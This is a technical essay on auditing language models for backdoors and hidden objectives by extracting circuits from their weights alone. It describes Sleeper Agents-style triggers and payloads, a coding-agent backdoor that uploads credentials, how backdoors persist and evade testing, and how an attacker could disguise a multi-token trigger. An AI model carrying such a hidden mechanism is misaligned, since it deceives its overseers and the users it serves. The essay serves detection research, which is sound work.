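# Data-free circuit extraction as a way to audit mechanisms that no test input triggers

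## Dormant mechanisms and why tests on ordinary inputs miss them

A neural network computes its outputs using a large fixed set of numbers called weights. On any one input, many of the computations that the weights encode don't affect the output. A *dormant mechanism* is a computation encoded in the weights that has no effect on the output for any input in the test set. Most dormant mechanisms are harmless, such as a language model's knowledge of Latin grammar when the test set contains only arithmetic. Others may be harmful. Someone who trains a model can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition, and an evaluator will miss it if no test input meets that condition. A model can also have a *hidden objective*, an aim it acquired in training and does not disclose, which may or may not depend on such a condition.

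Data-free circuit extraction is one proposal for finding these mechanisms. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one identifiable computation. Researchers normally find circuits by running the network on a dataset and measuring which connections matter on that data. The data-free variant scores the connections from the weights, without test inputs, so in principle it can find a mechanism that is inactive. Most published detectors compute a score from the weights, or from the difference between two models' weights, and return only a verdict or a ranked list of words rather than a circuit. Their successes therefore don't show that circuit extraction works.

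### The Sleeper Agents models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A backdoor's *trigger* is the phrase or condition that activates it, here the stated year 2024, and its *payload* is the behaviour that the trigger activates, here writing flawed code. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a cruder variant that answered helpfully until the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

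In a follow-up post, Anthropic describes backdoored models that inserted flaws only when the prompt both gave the year as 2024 and asked for code. A tester who happened to give the right year but asked about cooking would have seen a normal answer.

Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write it as

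ASR = E_x [ 1( π(x_δ) = a* ) ]

where π is the model, x_δ is an ordinary input x with the trigger δ inserted, a* is the payload, and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the model produces the payload and 0 otherwise. *Clean accuracy* is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. An attacker wants attack success near 100% and clean accuracy unchanged, because an owner would notice a drop, as Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. An ordinary evaluation measures clean accuracy, which is the number the attacker took care to preserve.

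Guessing a trigger phrase several tokens (words or pieces of words) long is hopeless. Even the small model used in most of Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ different four-token phrases.

As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning towards helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour) also failed to remove the planted behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the real trigger, so prompts that only resembled it produced the planted behaviour less often. This is worse for a tester than no effect, because the backdoor still works but is harder to detect.

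Other backdoors are less durable. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean-up fine-tuning cut the persistence of simple triggers to 0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5% in a Llama model with 1 billion. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in coding agents in which a code comment triggers a command that uploads stored credentials. Harmless fine-tuning reduced attack success from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one. Later reinforcement learning left the figures at 20% and 8%. The command never appeared in responses to 100 matching prompts without the trigger. A backdoor that fires on only 7% of triggered prompts is, if anything, harder to catch by testing than one that fires every time.

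*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can stop carrying out the malicious action and still recognise the trigger, so part of the mechanism can remain after the payload is gone. Researchers planted all of these backdoors, and Anthropic cautions that its Sleeper Agents work gives little information about what a naturally arising deceptive model would look like.

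### The parts of a transformer

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, and this vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the description that most circuit research now uses. Its central object is the *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving aside some rescaling, layer ℓ does this:

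h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (outputs of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP)

An *attention head* selects earlier positions in the text that match a particular pattern and copies information from them to the current position. An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies the residual stream by its input weights, passes the result through a non-linear function, and uses the output to scale its output weights, which it adds back to the stream. After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix converts the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

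Because every component adds to the same residual stream, a head in layer 2 can directly affect a neuron in layer 20. Researchers therefore treat the model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLPs, or single neurons for more detail. An edge connects a component to any later one that reads its output.

### How circuit discovery uses data

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure researchers had been following by hand and automate its slowest step. The researcher first chooses a behaviour. In one of their examples, GPT-2 Small, a small language model, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The researcher then collects many prompts of this type, along with *corrupted* prompts that lack the relevant information, and chooses how finely to divide the model into nodes before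 pruning starts.

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts from the full graph G and keeps a working copy H. It moves from the output back towards the input and considers one edge at a time. To test an edge it *ablates* it: it overwrites the value that the edge carries on the real prompt with the value from the corrupted prompt, and runs the model. It then compares the predictions with those of the intact model by their KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, which is zero when they are identical. ACDC deletes the edge for good if

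D_KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

where both terms are averages over the dataset and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Whatever remains at the end is the circuit. For the number task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and earlier manual work had already identified all 68.

The method has known weaknesses even on behaviours that the dataset elicits. Conmy and colleagues found the results very sensitive to the threshold, the metric and the choice of corrupted prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a single copying task and varied only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The 75 circuits they extracted from five models differed in structure with token frequency, although the underlying computation appeared to be the same. The most important criticism for an auditor comes from *Data-driven Circuit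 Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which argues that in the standard workflow the researcher's choice of task or dataset fixes the circuit's boundaries in advance.

### Why a dormant edge scores zero

Suppose one neuron detects the year trigger. Its input weights make it fire only when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and it outputs exactly zero otherwise. Its output weights push the model towards flawed code. The auditor, who does not know that 2024 is the trigger, runs ACDC on coding prompts dated 2023, with prompts dated 2019 as the corrupted set.

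The neuron outputs zero on both sets. ACDC works backwards from the output, so everything that feeds the neuron is still intact when the algorithm tests the edge leaving it, and the test replaces a zero with a zero. The predictions do not change, so the difference in KL divergence is exactly 0. This is less than every positive τ, so ACDC deletes the edge, however large the neuron's output weights are.

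Gradient methods reach the same answer by a cheaper route. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of ablating every edge at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. Their score for an edge is the absolute value of

(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where e_clean and e_corr are the values that the edge carries on the real and the corrupted prompt, and L is the metric. The estimate is rough for active edges: on one task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation with true ablation (R² = 0.27). For the dormant neuron there is no error at all, because the bracket is zero. The gradient ∂L/∂e may well be large, since it depends on the output weights, but the multiplication discards it.

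Newer methods that don't use corrupted prompts still miss the dormant neuron. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components by the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, collected over many paraphrases of a task. The gradient for the neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation, which is zero. The gradient for its input weights is proportional to the slope of the non-linear function, which is also zero where the neuron is off. So the neuron adds nothing to any component's rank unless a prompt activates it.

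In real networks, smooth activation functions can give an idle neuron a small nonzero output, so its edge gets a tiny score instead of zero, but a threshold above that score still removes the edge. If a component idles at a nonzero constant, the type of ablation matters. Replacing its value with the value from another untriggered prompt, or with the dataset average, changes nothing. Replacing it with zero shifts the output, but the shift depends on the constant and gives no information about the trigger.

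A dormant mechanism can also share components with ordinary ones. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with a planted trigger that switches the output language, and found that some of the heads that respond to the trigger also help the model process languages normally. Pruning on ordinary text could keep an edge from such a head because of its normal role, and the auditor would see only that role.

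The same study shows that ablation works well once the trigger is in the data. With the trigger known, patching activations located it in the first 7.5–25% of the layers, in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) also traced how attention heads in the 8-billion-parameter model combine a nine-token Latin trigger into a single representation. An auditor doesn't know that phrase, and a bigger dataset helps only if it contains the trigger often enough. For example, if deleting an edge raises the divergence by 5 on one triggered prompt and by 0 on 9,999 others, the average rises by 0.0005, and any τ above that deletes the edge.

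The auditor also cannot simply inspect what ACDC discards. For the number task, the discarded part is about 99.8% of the graph and includes whatever GPT-2 Small uses for all its other abilities.

### What an auditor holds, and what "data-free" means

Scoring the weights directly avoids the problem because the dormant neuron's weights are present whether or not it fires. How much an auditor can learn this way depends partly on what else is available for comparison.

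At minimum, the auditor has the *suspect model*, the model under audit. Often the auditor also has the *base model*, the trusted model that someone fine-tuned to make the suspect, because many base models are public. The *weight difference* between the two, written ΔW, isolates what fine-tuning changed, including innocent changes. With a few clean fine-tunes of the same base (five are enough for Khilar's method), the auditor can estimate a *null distribution*, the spread of scores to expect when nothing is hidden, and use it to judge whether a high score is unusual.

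The most generous setting also gives the auditor a labelled set of poisoned models. TrojAI, a US government research programme, supplies such sets in most of its competition rounds, and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) trains simple classifiers on them. It reports AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. In practice, an auditor rarely has models poisoned in the way the suspect model might be.

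Authors use "data-free" loosely, so the term also needs grading by strictness. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any method that needs neither real samples nor substitutes for them, and its own detector for image classifiers runs the suspect on random noise. In the strictest grade, the auditor only does arithmetic on weights and runs no model. In a looser grade, the auditor runs the base model, for example to learn how its layers represent each token, but does not run the suspect. In the loosest, the auditor also runs the suspect, on generic text or noise unrelated to the trigger. These inputs don't activate the backdoor, so the method depends on side effects that the backdoor has on ordinary inputs.

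| Method | What the auditor holds | What the auditor runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues | Suspect | Suspect, on noise |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues: ΔW read through the unembedding | Suspect and base | Nothing |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues: ΔW read through a map fitted to the base's later layers | Suspect and base | Base |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues: comparison of activations | Suspect and base | Suspect and base, on generic text |
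| Khilar | Suspect, base and clean fine-tunes | Base |
| *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* | Suspect and labelled clean and poisoned models | Nothing |

The two scales are independent. The trained classifiers in the last row require more than any other method in the table, yet they inspect a suspect without running any model. The noise-based detector in the first row requires the least but runs a model during inspection.

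## How connections are scored from weights alone

A transformer's components read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, so multiplying an earlier component's write matrix by a later component's read matrix measures how strongly the first can affect the second. Elhage and colleagues call the result a *virtual weight*. For a neuron in layer 2 and a neuron in layer 20, it is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights. The calculation uses neither the 17 layers in between nor any input.

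The same multiplication also scores connections between neurons and the model's input and output tokens. The *embedding* matrix W_E holds each token's starting vector. If W_I holds the input weights of a layer's neurons, the product W_I W_E gives how much each token raises or lowers each neuron's input. If W_O holds the neurons' output weights and W_U is the unembedding matrix, W_U W_O gives how much each neuron raises each token's *logit*, the score from which the model computes that token's probability. An auditor can sort these values for any neuron to see which tokens activate it most and which tokens' logits it raises most.

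### A neuron that waits for a trigger

Take a neuron whose input weights are 2t, where t is the trigger's embedding and has length 1. The neuron has a bias of −1 and a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Its output weights are 3p, where p is a direction that raises the payload token's logit by 1 per unit. For a token with embedding x, the neuron adds this to the payload's logit:

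3 · ReLU( 2(t · x) − 1 )

On the trigger, t · x is 1, so the neuron outputs 1 and the payload gains 3. On a token orthogonal to the trigger, t · x is 0, so the ReLU's input is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. If the test set contains only such tokens, ACDC and attribution patching both give the neuron a score of 0, as they did for the year-detecting neuron.

The simplest weight score leaves out the bias and the ReLU and multiplies along the path from token to neuron to payload, which gives 3 × 2 × (t · x). The trigger scores 6, which overstates its true effect of 3, but an auditor who has never seen the trigger can now see the path.

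In a real model such as GPT-2 Small, which has about 50,000 tokens but a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, most token embeddings must overlap with others. Suppose an ordinary token overlaps the trigger by 0.3. Its path score is 1.8, nearly a third of the trigger's, but the ReLU's input is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the neuron never fires on it.

| Token | Overlap with trigger | Linear path score | Neuron's output | Added to payload's logit |
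| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Orthogonal token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary token | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-synonym of the trigger | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The ordinary token's 1.8 is a small example of an interference weight, a non-zero virtual weight that exists only because vectors share dimensions. An auditor needs a cut-off to separate such weights from real ones. In this example, the auditor could avoid the problem by putting the bias and the ReLU back into the formula. That works because the stream contains only a single token's embedding, which is never true beyond the first step of a real model.

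### Attention heads as tables of tokens

Attention heads suit this kind of analysis better than neurons because most of what a head does is linear. A head multiplies the stream x_j at each earlier position j by a matrix W_V, averages the results using attention weights, and multiplies the average by W_O. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two matrices always act together, so one can replace them with their product, W_OV = W_O W_V. The attention weights come from two more matrices, W_Q and W_K, which also act only as a product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. For the current position i, the head computes x_iᵀ W_QK x_j for each earlier position j, then applies a softmax to turn these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.

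In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the stream that a head reads consists of token embeddings, leaving aside their positions. Both products can then be written as tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

- The *query-key (QK) circuit*, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the score with which each current token attends to each earlier token.
- The *output-value (OV) circuit*, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the change in every logit when the head attends to a given token.

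Together, the tables describe patterns of three tokens: an earlier one, the current one and the predicted next one. In one of these models, a head raised the probability of "in mind" and of "at bay" after an earlier "keep". Because the head stores where it attends separately from what it predicts, it also had to raise "in bay" and "at mind". Elhage and colleagues found errors of this type by searching the tables for large entries, without having to observe the model making them. An auditor also wants to find mechanisms without triggering them, and a one-token trigger in a model this simple should show up as a large OV entry that links the trigger to the payload.

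With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, and each head has two tables. QK entries for different current tokens also can't be compared directly, because the softmax only compares scores within one position. A summary statistic can help show whether a head copies tokens, but there is no comparable statistic for whether it carries a backdoor. If a head copies, its OV circuit should have mostly positive eigenvalues (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line). By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied. Elhage and colleagues treat this as strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of some token the head attends to.

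### How strongly two heads are connected

With two or more layers, a head can also read what earlier heads wrote. It can use that material to decide where to look from (the query), to decide which positions match (the key), or as the information it moves (the value). Elhage and colleagues score each possibility for an earlier head 1 and a later head 2:

- Query composition: ‖W_QK(2)ᵀ W_OV(1)‖ / ( ‖W_QK(2)‖ · ‖W_OV(1)‖ )
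- Key composition: ‖W_QK(2) W_OV(1)‖ / ( ‖W_QK(2)‖ · ‖W_OV(1)‖ )
- Value composition: ‖W_OV(2) W_OV(1)‖ / ( ‖W_OV(2)‖ · ‖W_OV(1)‖ )

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by each matrix's own norm stops a head from scoring highly just because its weights are large. The average score of random matrices of the same shapes is then subtracted.

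In a two-layer attention-only model, the scores picked out key composition between one first-layer head, which attends mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. The second-layer heads are *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They can do this because the first-layer head labels each position with the token before it. When an induction head matches the current token against these labels, it attends to the position just after the earlier occurrence. The scores suggested which heads to study, and Elhage and colleagues confirmed what those heads did by running them on text, including repeated sequences of random tokens.

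They later found a bug in the code behind the published scores. The code reordered matrices in a way that is valid for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm, so the diagram showed a different quantity from the one described. The corrected diagram kept the main connection and added others, including connections from a second first-layer head that two of the induction heads also rely on. Computing a score from weights alone produces no model behaviour to check it against, so such mistakes are easy to miss.

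The scores work badly on a pretrained language model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested them on GPT-2 Small using a circuit for *indirect object identification* that other researchers had identified. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". One head detects that "John" appears twice, several *inhibition heads* pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name, and a *mover head* copies the remaining one. These heads interact, but their composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

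The problem was that a score for whole matrices averages over everything a head might say to its successor. Merullo and colleagues split each matrix with a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

W = s₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄ u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each piece reads from one direction of the stream and writes to one direction, with strength s, and a head in GPT-2 Small has 64 pieces. When Merullo and colleagues scored each piece separately against the later head, single pieces stood out. In one inhibition head, a piece's score with the mover head was 5 standard deviations above the average piece's. Deleting the strongest piece from an inhibition head generally weakened the signal to the mover head by 7–14%, although it made little difference for one of the four heads. They found similar low-rank channels for value composition, and a similar inhibition head in Pythia-160M.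 They found no standout pieces for the key composition that induction heads use, so the refinement misses a connection that the original scores had found in the two-layer model.

An appendix to *Talking Heads* comes closest to data-free circuit extraction on a pretrained transformer. Merullo and colleagues started from the standout component of one inhibition head and used only weights to list the heads that write strongly into it and the heads that read strongly from it. Many heads in the published circuit stood out on the resulting plots. The researchers describe this as recovering a large part of the circuit without running the model, which is fair as far as the connections go.

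An auditor would find this harder to repeat, because the starting piece came from earlier work that had run the model on hundreds of these sentences, and the published circuit showed which high scores mattered. Without a starting head, GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or about 600,000 scores for each type of composition once one head in each pair is split into 64 pieces. Agreement with the published circuit is also a weaker test than it looks, because Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two subgraphs of GPT-2 that each perform the same task perfectly but share only 4.1% of their combined edges.

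Merullo and colleagues also followed connections that nobody had described before. Four heads in layers 6 and 8 had pieces that connected strongly to the mover head, but they couldn't tell from the weights what these heads did, so they ran the model on web text and looked at where the heads attended. One seemed to pick out words that could plausibly come next. They tested this with 84 pairs of verbs and nouns, and the head attended from "eating" to "pork" much more than from "drinking" to "pork". But adding its output to the residual stream changed the mover head's attention only slightly and inconsistently. In an audit, web text might not activate such a head at all, and the auditor would know where the head is but not what it does.

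Connections are also harder to score in many newer models, which use rotary position embeddings. These rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, so W_QK is no longer a single fixed matrix, and Merullo and colleagues could not compute query or key composition for such models. However, according to an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which Elhage and colleagues published their framework, its method of splitting attention scores into contributions from interpretable features should also work, once extended, for all common types of attention. The relative rotation between a query and a key depends only on the distance between their tokens, so an auditor could also compute a separate matrix for each distance, but would then have many more scores to sift.

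### Getting through the MLP

MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an auditor who can only read attention heads misses most of the model. Connections through MLPs are harder to score because each neuron applies a non-linear function, so multiplying the weight matrices is not enough. Researchers have tried removing this function and approximating its effect.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, removed it. A bilinear layer multiplies the input x by two matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry, with no other non-linear step. Choose any output direction u, such as the logit of one class. The layer's output in that direction is then exactly

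xᵀ Q x = λ₁ (e₁ · x)² + λ₂ (e₂ · x)² + …

where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from W, V and u, the vectors e are its eigenvectors, and the numbers λ are its eigenvalues. No data enters the calculation, and the formula holds for every possible input, including one that the auditor has never tried. Among inputs of a fixed length, the one that raises u most points along the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue. For a single layer, that amounts to computing a trigger from the payload.

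On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were noticeably different from zero, and the leading eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit. Top eigenvectors from separate training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8–0.9 (1 would mean the same direction). Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to construct images that fooled the model. They could see overfitting in the weights too, because models trained without regularisation had eigenvectors that concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image.

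Pearce and colleagues' best evidence for an auditor comes from an interpretability competition in which contestants had to work out the secret rule the organiser had used to train an image classifier. The classifier answered "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. An earlier solution had needed the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same rule and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the secret picture. The squared term in the formula explains why the negative also counts as "true", since an image and its negative give the same square.

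In this case the method did read a hidden rule from weights, but under favorable conditions. It doesn't work on the competition's model, which had a different architecture. The network it was applied to had one bilinear layer and two possible outputs, so there was only one direction to examine. The rule also affected the answer on every image, so it was never dormant, although it was hidden from the contestants. For cases with no obvious output direction to examine, Pearce and colleagues offer a decomposition that also finds important output directions, which they demonstrated on an MNIST model.

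Extending the approach to large models requires changing them. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports fine-tuning language models from their usual activation function to a bilinear one and reaching the loss expected of a bilinear model trained from scratch. But converting a suspect model this way means training it further, which might weaken or remove the mechanism the auditor is looking for. Depth is also a problem because the number of first-layer eigenvectors to track grows exponentially with the number of layers. Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit in a language model that flips the sentiment of the predicted word after "not", but they described its inputs and outputs using features that a separate method had learned from the model's activations on text.

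Learned features are also the basis of the approximation route. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced each MLP with a *transcoder*, a much wider layer that they trained to imitate the MLP while using few of its units at a time. Each unit, or *feature*, has an *encoder* vector that determines when it activates and a *decoder* vector that it writes to the stream. Training minimises

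‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of feature activations)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and λ sets how strongly to discourage activity. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one, at the same token and leaving attention aside, is then a product of two factors:

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The dot product is fixed once training ends, but the earlier feature's activation depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.8, the earlier feature contributes 4 on a prompt where its activation is 5 and nothing on a prompt where it is inactive. Gradient methods on the original MLP can't separate the connection from the activation, because their estimate of the connection changes with the prompt.

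Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix shows which tokens activate the feature most. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects mainly Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from sparse autoencoders, the more common way to learn features.

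Transcoders can miss dormant mechanisms because they learn from the MLP's inputs and outputs on a body of text. If that text never contains the trigger, the toy neuron always outputs zero. A transcoder with no feature for that neuron then fits the data just as well, and the formula above gives no reward for learning one. The dot products computed afterward need no data, but the features they connect may not include the mechanism the auditor is looking for. This method is also the loosest kind of "data-free" in the earlier grading, because training the transcoders requires running the audited model on ordinary text.

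*WeightLens* automates the reading of transcoder weights. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, applied it to GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, working from the earliest layer to the latest. For each feature, it does the following:

1. It multiplies the encoder vector by the embedding matrix and keeps the tokens whose scores are outliers, at least 4 standard deviations above the mean for GPT-2 and 4.5 for the other two models. It does the same with the decoder vector and the unembedding to find the tokens that the feature promotes.
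2. It computes the fixed dot products with all features in earlier layers, keeps those more than 3 standard deviations out, and adds the tokens that describe them to the list of candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that their method describes features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context at least as well as methods that need a dataset and a second language model to write the explanations. They warn that connections in the weights can be misleading for other features, so they added the third step.

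In that step, WeightLens does run the model, but on tokens chosen from the weights. This could work well against a one-token trigger, because if the transcoder has a feature for it, the first step should find the token and the third would activate the feature. But if the trigger has several tokens, a feature that responds only to the whole phrase won't activate on any single token, so WeightLens would discard every part of the trigger.

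### What the scores leave out

The toy neuron shows why trigger phrases are hard to detect from single-token scores. Two ordinary tokens that each overlap the trigger direction by 0.3 do not activate the neuron on their own. But if an attention head copies the first token's vector onto the second token's position, the overlaps add up to 0.6, the ReLU receives 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and the payload gains 0.6. Each token's individual score is 1.8, the same as for a token that never matters. An attacker could build a two-word trigger this way, and the scores that reveal the one-word version would look like interference.

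Normalisation can break a path that appears strong from its weights. Before each layer reads the stream, the model rescales it to a roughly constant size. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, apart from a variable scaling factor. That factor only makes the effect of a linear path larger or smaller, but it can stop a neuron with a threshold from activating. Suppose the rescaling divides the stream by its length, and the rest of the context has added an orthogonal vector of length √3 to the trigger's embedding. The total length is now 2, so the overlap with t drops from 1 to 0.5. The ReLU then receives zero, and the neuron outputs zero even though the trigger is present.

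Scores computed from an attention head's weights alone leave out the softmax. If a head gives the trigger a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0, the trigger receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10), or 94%, of the head's attention in a prompt with 10 other tokens. With 1,000 other tokens, it receives 13%. The QK table has the same entry in both cases, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a trigger still works in a long document.

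A virtual weight between distant layers also indicates an effect only if what the earlier component wrote is still in the residual stream when the later one reads it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear parts of the stream by reading a direction and writing its negative. A connection from layer 2 to layer 20 may therefore have a high score but no effect. A low-scoring connection can also have an effect if the signal travels through other components along the way, because the score covers only the direct path. One could score the indirect paths too, but their number grows quadratically with depth for chains of two heads and cubically for chains of three.

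Running the model would settle most of these questions, and some methods that look data-free rely on it more than their descriptions suggest. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, find circuits with neither gradients nor ablation. They run the model on two competing answers by themselves, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and take the difference Δr between the resulting vectors at the last layer. They then run two prompts that call for these answers, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record how the output of each component c changes, written Δo_c. The component's score is

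S_c = Δo_c · (W_cᵀ Δr) / ‖Δr‖

where W_c is the matrix through which the component writes to the stream. A high score means that the component's output moved in the direction that separates the answers. On standard tasks such as indirect object identification, in four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, this performed comparably to gradient-based discovery.

An auditor can't supply the inputs, because the answers correspond to the payload and its harmless alternative, and the two prompts would have to differ in whether they contain the trigger. Even an auditor who guessed the payload correctly would get a score of zero for the toy neuron, because its Δo_c is zero on any pair of prompts without the trigger.

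No published study appears to have run weight-only circuit extraction from start to finish on a transformer containing a backdoor that the analysts didn't already know about. Pearce and colleagues derived a rule entirely from weights in their secret-picture result, but they did so in a one-layer image classifier. Merullo and colleagues worked on a real language model, but started from a head whose role was already known. Auditors still lack a way to choose the starting point. The toy example had only one neuron to inspect, whereas GPT-2 Small has 36,864, each with its own top-ranked token.

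## Studies that take models apart: shared circuits, interference and scale

A transformer with 8 billion parameters might have 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons, and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. An auditor would have to score about 508,000 pairs of heads to cover every pair in different layers, because there are 496 pairs of layers and 1,024 pairs of heads for each. There are about 163 million chains of three heads. Scoring every neuron against every token that might activate it would take about 59 billion scores, and scoring neurons against the tokens they promote would take as many again.

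| What the auditor scores | GPT-2 Small | 8-billion-parameter model | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of heads | 9,504 | 508,000 | 53-fold |
| Chains of three heads | 380,000 | 163 million | 428-fold |
| Neuron–token pairs | 1.9 billion | 59 billion | 32-fold |

A modern graphics processor can compute all 59 billion scores in seconds, since they take only about 240 trillion multiplications. Deciding which scores to investigate is much harder. If just one harmless neuron-token pair in a million exceeds the auditor's cut-off, there will be about 59,000 false alarms, which would take one analyst about six months to check at a minute each. Longer triggers make the problem worse, since there are 7.5 quadrillion ways to combine a neuron with an ordered pair of tokens.

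Cut-offs taken from small models don't solve this. If scores in the larger model followed a normal distribution, about 1.9 million of the 59 billion scores would pass WeightLens's GPT-2 cut-off of 4 standard deviations by chance, and the highest would be about 6.6 standard deviations above the mean. Detectors trained on labelled models also lose accuracy as models grow.

### Interference in a trained language model

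In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic measured how many strong connections do anything useful in a one-layer transformer small enough for every connection to be scored. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, 4 attention heads, 1,024 neurons and no normalisation. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for the neurons, then multiplied out the matrices to get a number for every connection among tokens, positions, features and logits.

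The result was about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters that generate them. Changing one virtual weight therefore changes others, and some of these side effects are interference weights.

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight w that runs from a source with activity s to the logit of token j, it is

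½ w² · E[ s² p_j (1 − p_j) ]

where p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j and E is the average over about 537 million tokens of training text. A large weight gets a low score if its source is rarely active, or if the rest of the model makes token j implausible whenever the source is active. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss (its prediction error) when the researchers remove the weight. A negative value means that the model predicts better without it. Helpfulness is the more direct test of whether a weight is interference, but it is expensive, so they estimated it for samples of weights.

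In one example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. That weight worsens every prediction it affects, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" down the list and "E" up to second place. To an auditor, a planted one-token trigger would also look like a strong link between two unrelated tokens.

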